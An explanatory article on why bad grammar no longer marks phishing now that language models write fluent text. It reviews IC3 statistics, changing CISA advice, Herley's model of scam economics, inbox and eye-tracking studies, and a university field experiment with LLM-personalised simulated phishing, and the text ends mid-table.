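# How to tell whether a message is genuine when fluent writing no longer shows it

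## Bad grammar as a warning sign, and why it once worked

Phishing is fraud in which someone poses as a trusted sender, such as a bank, an employer or a delivery firm, to get a click, a password, personal data or money from the recipient. It is best known from email, but fraudsters also use text messages and phone calls. In spear phishing, the fraudster tailors the message to one named person, using facts such as a manager's name or the details of a recent order.

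The recipient of a message usually cannot see who really sent it and has to judge from the message itself. For years, public agencies and employers advised people to look at the writing, because a bank proofreads its letters and a message full of mistakes probably does not come from the bank. Spelling, grammar, phrasing and tone are language cues when a reader takes them as signs of fraud or legitimacy. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write fluent text for anyone at almost no cost. A fraudster no longer has to write well to send a well-written message, so the old advice has lost much of its basis.

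One regular American count of phishing comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the FBI collects reports from the public. The FBI puts phishing in one category with spoofing. The category covers unsolicited emails, texts and calls that claim to come from a legitimate company and ask for personal, financial or login details. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has these totals, from which the last column follows by division:

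| Year | Phishing and spoofing complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 298,878 | $18.7 million | $63 |
| 2024 | 193,407 | $70.0 million | $362 |
| 2025 | 191,561 | $215.8 million | $1,127 |

In *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025*, Strozniak (2026) highlighted the fall in phishing and spoofing complaints, but losses from these crimes were about three times as high in 2025 as in 2024. They drew more complaints than any other crime type in 2025, about 19% of the 1,008,597 total, but accounted for only about 1% of the $20.877 billion in losses. They are not on IC3's list of the ten costliest crime types.

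That share of losses is small partly because each complaint has only one crime type. A phishing email that leads to a fraudulent bank transfer may be counted as business email compromise, in which criminals imitate or take over a business account to redirect payments. Losses in that category came to $3.05 billion in 2025. It is also hard to tell from the figures whether language models are behind the rise. The FBI marks a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI, and only 803 of the phishing and spoofing complaints did. Someone who fell for a fluent email would seldom have had a reason to mention AI, since good prose doesn't show who or what wrote it.

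### How the official advice changed

Bad grammar lost its place as a warning sign over successive versions of the phishing advice that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes for the American public. CISA's undated page *Avoiding Social Engineering and Phishing Attacks* says: "Poor grammar and sentence structure, misspellings, and inconsistent formatting are other indicators." It explains that reputable institutions employ people to write and check what they send to customers. CISA's *Phishing* (2021), a card for organisations, also lists misspelling and poor grammar as warning signs. Georgia Highlands College was still passing the older page's text on to its students in October 2022, in its *National Cybersecurity Awareness Month Tip* (2022).

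People learned to treat bad grammar as a warning sign. One participant in the study *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* (2024) checked the punctuation of incoming mail because a computer class had taught them that phishing emails contain misspellings.

By October 2023, CISA was treating poor writing as a weaker sign of phishing. Its *Avoid Phishing Scams with Three Simple Tips* (2023) lists it last among the common signs, followed by the words "less common". The agency later dropped it from the list. *Recognize and Report Phishing*, an undated CISA page that links to the agency's 2024 awareness campaign, says "A common sign used to be poor grammar or misspellings." It explains that some emails are now flawless because of AI and tells readers to rely on the other signs, which are urgent or emotional language, requests for personal and financial information, shortened links from unknown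 sources, and slightly wrong addresses such as "amazan.com". It advises anyone still in doubt to look up another way to contact the supposed sender.

The new list keeps one language cue, an urgent tone. It may last longer than bad spelling did, because fraudsters who want victims to act before thinking have a reason to sound urgent. The revision is also incomplete, since the new page refers readers to the older one for further tips, and the older page still lists poor grammar as an indicator.

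*How to spot a phishing email*, from the British government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign, still includes spelling and grammar mistakes in its checklist, below a warning that fake emails have become more convincing with the rise of AI. Sandy Radesky, an associate director at CISA, said that telling users not to click on malicious emails is "not sufficient" because many users in every organisation do click, so organisations also need controls that limit the damage afterwards.

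### When a cue carries information

A sign of fraud is useful only if it appears more often in fraudulent mail than in honest mail, so knowing how common it is in fraudulent mail is not enough.

Suppose a person receives 1,000 messages, of which 200 are frauds, and errors appear in 60% of the frauds and 10% of the genuine messages. Then 120 frauds and 80 genuine messages contain errors, so a message with errors has a 60% chance of being a fraud. The messages without errors include 80 frauds and 720 genuine ones, so a message without errors has a 10% chance of being a fraud. Someone who ignored the errors would put the chance at 20% for every message.

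The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability based on evidence. The odds of fraud before reading are 1 to 4. Errors are six times as common in frauds as in genuine mail (60% against 10%), so finding one multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 4, which is a probability of 60%. The size of the change depends only on the ratio between the two error rates. If honest senders also made mistakes in 60% of their messages, the ratio would be one and finding an error would not change the odds.

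If the share of frauds with errors drops to 35% while genuine mail stays as it was, a message with errors is a fraud 47% of the time and one without errors 15% of the time. This is roughly the situation that "less common" describes, where the cue still works, but weakly. If the share drops to 10%, the same as for genuine mail, 20 frauds and 80 genuine messages have errors, while 180 frauds and 720 genuine messages don't. Both groups are then 20% fraudulent, so checking for errors no longer helps to identify fraud.

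A reader who keeps the old habit after that point makes two mistakes. They trust clean messages, which used to deserve some trust but are now twice as risky as the reader believes. They also throw out messages with bad spelling, most of which come from honest people (four out of five in this example), including some writing in a second language.

### Why fraudulent messages had errors

The numbers above are based on the assumption that fraudsters wrote worse than honest senders. The reason they did is less obvious than it looks, and there are two quite different explanations.

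One explanation is that fluent writing was a costly signal, meaning one that is informative because some senders find it harder or more expensive to produce than others. A bank already pays people to write and proofread, so one more clean email costs it almost nothing. A fraudster working alone in a foreign language had to learn that language better or pay someone who knew it. While this difference lasted, good prose was mild evidence that a message came from a real institution. Language models remove the difference, so good prose no longer provides that evidence.

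Another participant in *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* trusted emails that contained advice on phishing, explaining that "Fake emails usually don't give you methods to identify fake emails". Unlike fluent writing, this sign was always easy to fake, because any fraudster can paste such advice into a footer in seconds. If recipients come to rely on it, fraudsters have every reason to do so.

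The costly-signal explanation is plausible, but official advice offers little support for it. CISA's remark about proofreaders explains why genuine mail has few errors, but it does not show that error-free writing was hard for criminals to produce, since they could always copy genuine messages. The Center for Internet Security's *A Short Guide for Spotting Phishing Attempts* predicts that generative AI will remove signs such as poor grammar, and also reports that attackers steal real correspondence from hacked accounts and work it into their campaigns. So the explanation probably fits best where the fraudster had to write something new or answer a victim's questions.

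The other explanation, from Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, is that crudeness benefits the scammer. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) examines emails that promise the recipient a share of a fortune that someone needs help moving out of the country. Victims then send advance payments to make the supposed transfer possible. Herley asked why so many of these emails name Nigeria when the scam is notorious. In May 2011, "Nigerian Scam" was one of the five completions Google suggested for "Nigeria". Since scammers lie about everything else, they could surely claim to write from another country, such as Portugal.

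Herley's answer is that the scammer has a sorting problem. Among N recipients, a share d is "viable", which means that pursuing them ends in a net gain of G. Pursuing anyone else costs C and brings in nothing. If the scammer pursues a share tp of the viable people (true positives) and a share fp of the rest (false positives), the expected return is

N × (d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C)

Pursuing everybody is profitable for a scammer only when d, the fraction of people who are viable targets, is greater than C / (G + C), where G is the gain from a success and C is the cost of a failure. If one person in a hundred is viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs.

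In this scam, sending the first email takes almost no effort. The work starts when someone replies and the scammer has to correspond with them, sometimes by phone as well, so the wording of the first email determines whom the scammer will spend time on. An absurd story puts off nearly everyone who would have become suspicious later, and the few who still reply are the most likely to pay.

To see the size of the effect, again with invented numbers, suppose a scammer writes to 10,000 people, takes $1,000 from each victim and spends $20 worth of time on each reply. A polished message draws replies from 50 people who will pay and 2,000 who won't, while a crude one draws replies from 40 who will pay and 100 who won't.

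| | Polished message | Crude message |
|---|---|---|
| Total replies | 2,050 | 140 |
| Income from victims | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost at $20 per reply | $41,000 | $2,800 |
| Profit at $20 per reply | $9,000 | $37,200 |
| Profit at 10 cents per reply | $49,795 | $39,986 |

The polished message brings the scammer ten more victims than the crude one, worth $10,000 in total, but also 1,900 more people who reply and never pay. If each reply costs $20 to handle, the 1,910 extra replies cost $38,200, and the crude message is far more profitable. If each costs 10 cents, the extra replies cost only $191, and the polished message is more profitable. The two break even at about $5.24 per reply.

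Sorting targets matters more when potential victims are scarcer. In one of Herley's calculations, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the attacker can rank a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. With 10% of the population viable, the most profitable strategy makes victims of 8.18% of the population. With 1% viable, that falls to 0.34%. A tenfold drop in potential victims cuts actual victims about 24-fold, because the attacker has to pass over most of the people who would have paid to avoid the many who would not.

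The model's arithmetic is sound, but Herley's only evidence that it applies to real scams is one count from a website that catalogues scam emails. In that count, 51% of the messages named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. This confirms the pattern Herley set out to explain but not his explanation, since scammers who simply copied one another's scripts would produce the same percentages. A direct test would need reply rates and payment rates for a plain and an outlandish version of the same email, along with the hours that scammers spend on each reply. The paper has none of these. Herley judges that a less outlandish email would "almost certainly" bring in more victims and less profit, but he deduces this from the model.

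The flyingpenguin blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* objects that victims often carry on despite warnings from friends, family and banks because they are confident they can handle the situation, so lack of information is not what sets them apart. The post also calls Herley's premise close to a tautology. That is partly fair, because if "the most gullible" just means people who answer an absurd email, then an absurd email selects them by definition. But whether those people are likelier to pay than people who answer a sensible email is something that could be measured, and the scammer's profit depends on it.

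Herley's paper on Nigerian scams is about far-fetched stories and does not mention spelling. Press coverage stretched its argument to include typos. A Fox News report described the scam email as "complete with typos" and presented the typos and the story together as a way of weeding out intelligent people. Typos might work as a filter in the same way, but Herley offers no evidence that they do, and one of his arguments suggests otherwise. He rejects stupidity as the reason scammers name Nigeria, partly because the scam demands mastery of a language that most Nigerians did not grow up speaking.

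The filter also has little to do with phishing emails that lead to a fake login page. The victim types in a password and nobody has to write back, so the fraudster loses almost nothing on a wasted click. Herley treats zero cost as a special case, with spam as an approximate example, because an attacker who loses nothing on a failure has no reason to be selective. A cleaner message was always better for this kind of phishing, so only the costly-signal explanation or carelessness can account for the errors.

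For scams that do need a conversation, AI changes the cost of a reply, which the model's result depends on. The FBI reports that criminals in investment scams use AI to generate thousands of conversations quickly, each of which looks different to the person receiving it. If a program writes the replies, the cost of each falls from something like the $20 in the example towards the 10 cents, and a scammer who once gained from putting people off now gains from sounding plausible to all of them. The two explanations differ about the past, but both imply that fraudulent messages will read like honest ones.

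### Discernment, suspicion and signatures

Recipients also have to sort real messages from fraudulent ones. McCamant explains in *About*, a set of university lecture slides on Herley's paper, that with any imperfect detection method, fewer false alarms mean more misses, and the user picks the balance by moving a threshold. A recipient who deletes every doubtful message will miss few frauds but lose a good deal of real mail.

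Discernment is the ability to tell fraudulent messages from genuine ones, which is different from being suspicious of all of them. In the earlier example, when errors were still a good sign of fraud, a reader who rejected every message with errors stopped 120 of the 200 frauds (60%) and lost 80 of the 800 genuine messages (10%). The gap between those percentages is a simple measure of discernment. Suppose the frauds no longer contain errors, and the alarmed reader rejects half of all messages at random. This stops 100 frauds, nearly as many as before, but it also loses 400 genuine messages, so the gap is zero. A trainer who counted only rejected frauds would see a small decline, even though the reader could no longer tell the two kinds apart.

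More caution cannot restore the gap between how genuine and fraudulent messages read. Readers need another sign that fraudsters find hard to produce, and one candidate is a digital signature, a code that the sender's software computes from the message and a secret key that only the sender holds. Anyone can check the code with a matching public key, which the sender publishes. If somebody changes even one character of the message, the check fails. Nobody can make a valid code for a new message without the secret key, so a language model's fluency does not help a fraudster forge one. A valid signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed this exact text. The reader still has to know whose key it is, because a fraudster can sign a fraudulent message with their own key.

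## Which signs people use: the test-inbox experiments

Bad grammar may distinguish fraudulent emails from genuine ones even if readers don't act on it. To study what readers do, researchers often give volunteers a test inbox of phishing and genuine emails and record which ones they keep or delete. Parsons, Butavicius and colleagues (2015), in *Do Users Focus on the Correct Cues*, used the same 50 emails to study both the mail and the readers. Half of the emails were phishing, and the set covered subjects such as banking, shopping and social networks.

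The researchers gathered the signs that people in earlier studies had relied on and grouped them into 13 cues. Five raters, four registered psychologists and one person with a PhD in information security, then judged every email on every cue. For most cues, they rated their agreement with a statement, such as that the email had spelling or grammatical irregularities, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

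Five cues differed enough between genuine and phishing emails to pass a strict statistical test. Genuine emails had more legitimate-looking links, more plausible senders, more personal details and a more consistent message. Phishing emails had more errors, with an average rating of 2.35 against 1.62, but this difference only just passed the test and was far smaller than the one for links. The midpoint of the scale is 3, so raters on average leaned towards disagreeing that a phishing email contained errors.

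For the second stage, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 59 university students had managed the same 50 emails in a role-play. Nobody had told the students that the study was about phishing. They could flag each email for follow-up, leave it in the inbox, delete it, or delete it and block the sender. Keeping a genuine email or deleting a phishing one counted as correct. For each cue, the researchers compared the students' scores on emails that had it with their scores on emails that didn't.

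| Cue | Rating, phishing | Rating, genuine | Correct without the cue | Correct with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate-looking links | 2.01 | 4.16 | 46% | 58% |
| Personalised to the recipient | 1.47 | 3.18 | 44% | 67% |
| Plausible sender | 3.07 | 4.40 | 50% | 52% |
| Spelling or grammar errors | 2.35 | 1.62 | 55% | 43% |
| Urgency | 2.98 | 2.44 | 55% | 42% |
| Legal or copyright text | 2.50 | 2.50 | 55% | 45% |
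| Professional look | 3.49 | 3.90 | 44% | 54% |

### Why the scores cannot isolate one cue

Students correctly handled 43% of the emails with errors and 55% of those without, which is not evidence that errors helped them. Errors were more common in phishing emails, so students who treated errors as a warning and deleted those emails should have scored higher on them.

The scores don't show that students ignored errors either, because the score on any group of emails depends on how many of them are phishing. This is clearest for personalisation, where Parsons and colleagues give the counts. Of the 17 personalised emails, 2 were phishing, compared with 23 of the other 33.

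Now imagine a student who reads nothing and keeps 70% of all emails at random. This student is right about 70% of the genuine emails and 30% of the phishing ones, which gives these scores:

- personalised emails: (15 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.3) / 17 = 65%
- other emails: (10 × 0.7 + 23 × 0.3) / 33 = 42%

The real students scored 67% and 44%, so personalisation appears to have improved their judgement by 23 points. But a student who never read the emails would have shown the same gap. Errors could appear to worsen judgement for the same reason. If two thirds of the emails with errors were phishing, that student would get 43% of them right, the same as the real students.

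The same figures give an overall score of about 52%. With equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails, any blind sorting averages 50%, so these students showed very little discernment. The score may somewhat understate their ability, because they were managing someone else's mail without knowing which bank or social network that person used, and a student might delete a genuine email simply because it looked dull.

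Each email also carried several cues at once. A phishing email with bad grammar might have a strange link and no name in its greeting, and a student who deleted it could have been reacting to any of these. Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore do not show the influence of any single cue. To measure that, a researcher would need to randomly assign people to receive one of two versions of the same email, one with errors and one without.

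Legal text is a partial exception because it was equally common in phishing and genuine emails. The mix of emails therefore can't easily explain why students did ten points worse when legal text was present. More likely, the text misled them. A fraudster can easily paste in a copyright notice, or anti-phishing advice like the kind that one participant in *Why People Still Fall for Phishing Emails* trusted.

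### How many phishing emails had errors

Long before language models, many phishing emails had no obvious spelling or grammar errors. In *F for Fake* (2011), Blythe, Petrie and Clark examined the 100 scams that the anti-phishing site MillerSmiles had archived for 26 to 31 October 2009, 82% of which posed as banks or building societies. They found no obvious errors in 38% of the 100 scams, one or two in half, and three or more in only 11%.

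The mistakes were mostly small, such as a missing "the", a wrong tense or "we advice you". These are typical of someone writing in a second language, which fits the idea that some fraudsters found it harder to write fluent English. But many of the emails without mistakes contained text copied from real advertisements for banking or security services.

About 60% of these scams contained an error, the same share as in the previous section's worked example. A reader who deleted misspelled mail and trusted the rest would have trusted 38 of the 100 scams. A reader who deleted only mail with three or more errors would have trusted 89.

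Neil, Dawkins and colleagues got quite different results in a later count, *Peering into the Phish Bowl* (2023). They applied a checklist of 23 cues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to 59 phishing emails. The emails came from the public "phish bowls" of three American colleges and universities, which are collections of phishing emails that people there have reported. Spelling or grammar irregularities appeared in 50 of the 59 emails (85%) and made up 204 of the 754 cues counted, more than any other cue.

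These figures are not good evidence that fraudsters' English got worse between 2009 and 2023, because Blythe and colleagues counted obvious errors, while the NIST checklist covers irregularities of any size. Also, as Neil and colleagues point out, a phish bowl contains only the emails that somebody detected. Suppose half of all phishing emails contain errors and people report those five times as often as the clean ones. Then 83% of the reported emails will contain errors. The MillerSmiles archive also depends on reports, so the true share of clean scams in 2009 was probably higher than 38%.

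Neither count included genuine mail. Of the three, only Parsons and colleagues' ratings compare genuine mail with fake mail, and the average ratings for errors differed by less than one point on a five-point scale.

Fraudsters imitated a work or business process in 92% of the phish bowl emails, a larger share than contained errors, and posed as a friend, colleague or authority figure in 86%. Unlike errors, these features are also common in genuine mail. A real payroll office, for example, also sends messages about payroll.

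### What people say they look for

A widely repeated figure from 2026 suggests that most employees still rely on errors to spot scams. *Employees Are Overconfident in Their Ability to Spot Scams* (2026), a post by the security-training company KnowBe4, reports that 70% rank typos, fonts or grammatical errors as their "No. 1 warning sign". The post credits the figure to Trustmi, a payment-security company, and the wording comes from Trustmi's press release. The survey covered 1,000 American employees whose work involves payments, according to *Trustmi survey finds confidence gap in payment fraud* (Tarre, 2026).

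The press release also reports that 25% of respondents chose an unfamiliar sender, 22% unusual urgency and 16% a suspicious invoice. Together with the 70%, these add up to 133%, so respondents can't each have named a single top sign. The 70% is probably the share who included typos, fonts or grammar among their signs. That category also covers three signs, which makes it easier to choose than a category with one.

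Even so, the lead over the other signs is large, and it is plausible that people are repeating advice they were taught for years. Trustmi found the habit most common among the youngest workers, with 82% of Generation Z reporting it compared with 50% of baby boomers. We can't tell from the survey whether the habit helps or harms them, because nobody in it had to judge a message. Trustmi also sells protection against the kind of fraud it says employees will miss.

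Blythe and colleagues compared people's stated habits with their performance. They asked 224 people, most of them well educated and used to computers, to sort ten phishing emails from ten genuine advertisements and charity appeals. They also asked whether spelling or grammatical mistakes in an official email would make the respondents suspicious. Most said yes, but how strongly people agreed did not predict how well they sorted the emails. One would expect this when so many scams are free of such mistakes.

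The researchers had left a few errors and inconsistencies in the survey's text, and some respondents wrongly suspected that the survey itself was a phishing attack. Some of those who finished it refused to give the email address they needed to receive their £10 voucher, thinking that the voucher was bait.

Interviews give a more varied picture than Trustmi's figures. In *Oh, sh\*t! I actually opened the document!* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and Ferguson, 2024), 40 students wearing virtual-reality headsets sorted messages from their own spam folders and explained their reasoning aloud. They most often mentioned the message's context, such as an improbable request or a subject line full of exclamation marks, followed by an unknown sender. Students also mentioned typos, and one said they "don't think the hackers have good grammar". Only two described checking links in detail. Gmail had already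 marked these messages as spam, so the students were often explaining the filter's judgement.

Blythe and colleagues interviewed eight blind people, whose screen readers turned misspelled words into garbled sounds. "I've never thought of my screen reader as a security device before," one of them said. Screen readers also expose visual tricks such as "L1oyds", with the number 1 in place of a letter, which sounds nothing like the bank's name. None of the ten sample scams fooled the interviewees. But they were all very experienced with computers, and in the larger survey the 32 blind or partially sighted respondents did no better than the others. A fluent message would also contain no misspellings for a screen reader to garble.

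### Where people look

People's accounts of what they check don't always match what they do when they aren't expecting fraud. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024) had 115 university students and staff play temporary office workers handling email for a student club's event. Each had 15 minutes to deal with 20 or 30 messages, four of which were phishing. The researchers used a language model to write those four from public information about the club, then adjusted them by hand. They did not tell participants that any messages were fraudulent.

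Participants fell for an average of 2.7 of the four emails, either by entering their details on a fake page or by opening a malicious attachment. Only one of the 115 resisted all four. About credit card details, 30% of participants fell for the email that asked for them, while 82% fell for one that asked for a university login. Several people said they distrusted any message about money, but they did not seem to treat a password as equally sensitive.

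An eye tracker recorded where 78 of the participants looked. The more phishing emails in which they spent at least two seconds on the sender's name and address, the fewer they tended to fall for (a correlation of −0.36, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is no relation). Participants hovered over a link and looked at its real address only twice in the whole experiment, and both times they reported the email as phishing.

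After the researchers revealed the purpose of the study, they gave participants paper copies of the phishing emails and asked them to circle anything suspicious. In 290 of 408 cases (71%), people circled the sender. So most of them knew that the sender was a warning sign and could find the problem when asked to look. In 94 cases, participants said they had fallen for an email because they trusted its sender, but they had looked at the sender's details for more than two seconds in only ten of those cases.

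The correlation does not prove that looking at the sender protected anyone, since people who check the sender may be more careful in other ways too. Looking is also not enough if the reader cannot interpret the address. One of the fake pages used the domain "docs-google.online", which resembles the real "docs.google.com". Participants who looked at a fake page's address in the browser were no less likely to enter their details on it.

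Conway, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Forest or trees?*, found no sign that checking the sender helped. They blurred 20 emails and had people click on a part, such as the logo, greeting or sender's address, to make it readable. Only one part was readable at a time, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long. The 87 people in the analysis identified 81% of the phishing emails and 80% of the genuine ones. Neither spending longer on the sender's address nor opening it first was linked to catching more phishing, and the same was true of every other part.

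The difference between the two results may come from what the participants knew. Conway and colleagues asked people to classify emails as phishing or legitimate, so everyone was already looking for fraud. In the office role-play, the people who checked the sender may have been the few who were already suspicious. The phishing emails in the blurring experiment also contained other clues, including grammatical errors, so people who skipped the address could still catch them from the text. Conway and colleagues suspect that people judge a phishing email by an overall impression and not by any one part. They may be right, but the experiment is fairly weak evidence for this, since failing to find a pattern among 87 people does not mean that there is none.

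Even a reader who notices something wrong may go ahead. In a survey described in the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *Smarter than your boss?* (2026), 42% of employees said they had felt suspicious during workplace scams that succeeded. In a later survey by Trustmi (2026), 71% of employed respondents had found an error or suspicious detail in a message, document or request only after responding to it, sharing it or acting on it.

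### Catching more phishing, losing more real mail

The drawbacks of suspicion are clearer in an experiment by Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), reported in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*. They asked 150 psychology students in Sydney to filter 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails for a PhD student. The students could keep each email, bin it or seek more information. Unlike the students in the 2015 analysis, they knew they were looking for phishing.

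| Action | Phishing emails | Genuine emails |
|---|---|---|
| Binned | 66% | 22% |
| Kept | 26% | 71% |
| Sought more information | 8% | 7% |

The students binned phishing three times as often as genuine mail, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. On the simple measure from the previous section, the gap between the two rates is 44 percentage points. But students who did better on phishing tended to do worse on genuine mail (correlation −0.29).

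If students had differed only in how well they could tell phishing from real email, the better ones would have done better on both, and the correlation would have been positive. If they had differed only in how suspicious they were, it would have been strongly negative, because a student who throws out more of everything catches more phishing and loses more real mail. The correlation was −0.29, which suggests that students differed in both ways, with differences in suspicion having somewhat more effect.

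The scoring probably makes the trade-off look weaker than it was. Kleitman and colleagues counted seeking more information as correct for both kinds of email, so students who often did this tended to score well on both. This raises the correlation between the two scores, which a trade-off would lower.

Some students did seem better than others at telling phishing from genuine mail. Those who scored higher on a test of verbal reasoning did better on both phishing (a correlation of 0.28) and genuine mail (0.24). Students' own ratings of their ability to detect phishing correlated more weakly with their results, at 0.16 and 0.08. Students whose first language was not English handled 73% of genuine mail correctly, compared with 80% for native speakers.

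Distraction can also make people more trusting. In the blurring experiment, half the participants had to remember a pattern of coloured squares while they judged each email. After allowing for other differences, they identified about 7 percentage points fewer phishing emails than the rest, but about 9 points more of the genuine ones. Overall, they were about as good as the rest at telling the two apart.

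The Sydney students did not reliably treat errors as a warning sign. Three of the four phishing emails they kept most often contained spelling or grammar mistakes, and so did two of the four genuine emails they binned most often. These eight emails are a small selection from the extremes, but they show that students could keep a phishing email despite its mistakes and bin a genuine one because of them.

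The Sydney rates would also mean something different in an ordinary inbox, where far fewer than half of the messages are phishing. If 10 in every 1,000 messages were phishing, a reader binning messages at those rates would remove about 7 phishing emails and 218 genuine ones. A reader who expects mostly genuine mail will bin much less and so miss more phishing. Kleitman and colleagues also cite research that found no significant relation between people's scores on a phishing test and the security of their own computers.

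Seeking more information can avoid the trade-off, because the reader puts off keeping or binning the email until they know more. Students who did this more often were better at catching phishing, but on average students did it for fewer than one email in ten. About 35% of their descriptions of what they would do included a sound way to check, such as asking IT staff or contacting a known sender by another route. Another 17% included something that could make matters worse, such as replying, clicking the link or opening the attachment.

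## Fluent and personalised phishing: a field experiment in Braunschweig

People wrote the phishing emails in the 2015 and 2018 test inboxes. Language models now write a good deal of fraudulent mail, but estimates of their share range from 14% to more than 80%, partly because the researchers and companies making the estimates counted different things.

### How much fraudulent mail language models write

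The highest figures come from the security industry. *SoK* (2025), an academic survey of phishing with language models, cites KnowBe4's finding that language models were used in 82% of phishing emails. It gives no method alongside the figure, which means little unless we know how KnowBe4 recognised a machine-written email.

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, put AI-supported phishing at more than 80% of observed worldwide social engineering, which is the attempt to manipulate people into giving up money, data or access. The passage that AutoSPF, a vendor, quotes includes the word "reportedly", so ENISA was probably repeating someone else's figure. "AI-supported" is also a loose category that could include cloned voices as well as written text.

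Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda Networks studied hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had caught. Nobody can tell for certain whether a language model wrote a particular email, but almost no email text came from one before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The researchers could therefore treat an older email as a false alarm if a detection program labelled it machine-written, and count how often this happened. They ran three such programs on the old mail and on emails they had generated themselves.

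Using the most precise program, they estimated that by April 2025 language models had written at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages in the collection. These estimates are cautious, and the share had been rising since ChatGPT's launch, so it is probably higher now. But spam and business email compromise differ from phishing. Much spam only advertises something, and a fraudster posing as a manager may ask for a transfer without including a link. The measurements therefore neither support KnowBe4's 82% nor rule it out.

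Hao, the lead author of the same research, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly use AI to remove typos and grammatical errors, and have not changed their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes the machine-written emails as more formal than the others, with fewer errors. It also reports that attackers seem to send reworded versions of one message to see which gets past filters and draws the most clicks.

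### Four kinds of email

Researchers have to send emails to people's real inboxes to find out whether this polish makes phishing more effective. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues emailed 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. Their emails were part of the simulated phishing that the university regularly sends its staff as training.

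They began by searching the web for each employee's email address. They found public information linked to 4,010 addresses and none for the other 3,731, whose owners could therefore receive only generic emails. The experiment compared four kinds of email:

- A generic email by a human writer asked people to reset their password for Nextcloud, the university's file-sharing service. The researchers adapted it from a template that the university had used in earlier training.
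- A generic email by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, invited people to a survey on communication within the university, in English and the local language. The researchers chose it from three that the model had produced.
- Personalised emails by smaller models, which ran on the researchers' own computers, drew on the public information about each person. Most were about university matters, such as a conference or a possible collaboration, and came from invented people at outside organisations.
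- Personalised emails by a senior researcher who specialises in phishing used the same information and the same invented senders. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing.

From the 4,010 people with public information, the researchers randomly chose 100 for the emails personalised by a researcher and 600 for the two generic emails. The other 3,310 received a machine-personalised email. Anyone who clicked a link saw a page explaining that the email was part of the training.

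| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate, sent | Click rate, delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Generic, machine-written | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Personalised, machine-written | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Personalised, human-written | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.0% | 24.2% |

The paper's headline rate for the machine-personalised emails, 10.0%, is a percentage of emails sent. Its other three rates are percentages of emails delivered, and the comparable rate for the machine-personalised emails is 10.4%.

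The table suggests that personalisation added a lot, while fluent machine writing added nothing measurable on its own. Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and an estimated $100 on computing to produce 4,010 emails, or about 3 cents each, not counting the work of building the software. Each click on a machine-personalised email cost about 30 cents. The human writer needed 11 hours and 40 minutes for 100 emails, or about 29 minutes per click.

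### Does fluency really add nothing?

The two generic emails differed in subject as well as authorship. A password reset and a survey invitation give people different reasons to click, which could hide an effect of the writing. Staff had also received similar password emails in the university's 2024 training, when 5.3% of scientific staff and 7.0% of other employees clicked. If the training had taught them to recognise these emails, the survey invitation should have had an advantage. It did no better, but a survey is also easier to ignore than a password problem.

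The human-written email was ahead by 0.4 percentage points, but this could be due to chance. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 points in favour of the human-written email to 0.9 points in favour of the machine-written one, so the experiment could have missed a gain of about a fifth from machine writing.

A more basic limit is that the experiment included no deliberately clumsy emails. It compared a language model with a competent human writer and found no clear difference. Hao describes attackers using AI to correct bad writing, but the experiment can't show how many more clicks that brings them.

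*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier test in a large organisation, also found that human-written and machine-written emails did about equally well overall, though each did better in some scenarios and on some measures. In lateral phishing, the attacker writes from an account inside the victim's own organisation.

### How much did personalisation add?

Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. This matches the click rates for all personalised emails, including the human-written ones, and all generic ones (10.8% against 3.9% of delivered emails). BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the lead author's research institute, gives a factor of 2.4, which matches a rate of 10.0% against the human-written generic email's 4.1%.

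Both factors overestimate the effect of personalisation, because the people who received generic emails differed from those who received personalised ones. About 86% of the generic group had no public information online, and they clicked on only 3.6% of the generic emails delivered to them. People with public information clicked on 5.9%. More of the addresses without public information may have belonged to people who seldom read their university mail.

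The fair comparison is among people with public information, because the researchers assigned them at random to generic or personalised emails. These people clicked on 32 of 547 generic emails (5.9%) and 330 of 3,177 machine-personalised ones (10.4%), so personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. If personalisation had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments. The machine-written generic email alone got 18 clicks from 264 deliveries (6.8%), and chance could just about explain the difference between that rate and the personalised one.

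Even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of personal detail from that of subject matter. The personalised emails were mostly about academic opportunities, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. Nobody received a generic conference invitation, which a fraudster could send to a whole university without researching anyone. Such an email might have got some of the extra clicks that the personalised emails got.

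The gain also depended on how much information the models had about each person. The researchers divided people into three roughly equal groups by the length of the profile a model had written about them from the web search.

| Length of profile | Clicks on machine-personalised emails | Clicks on generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
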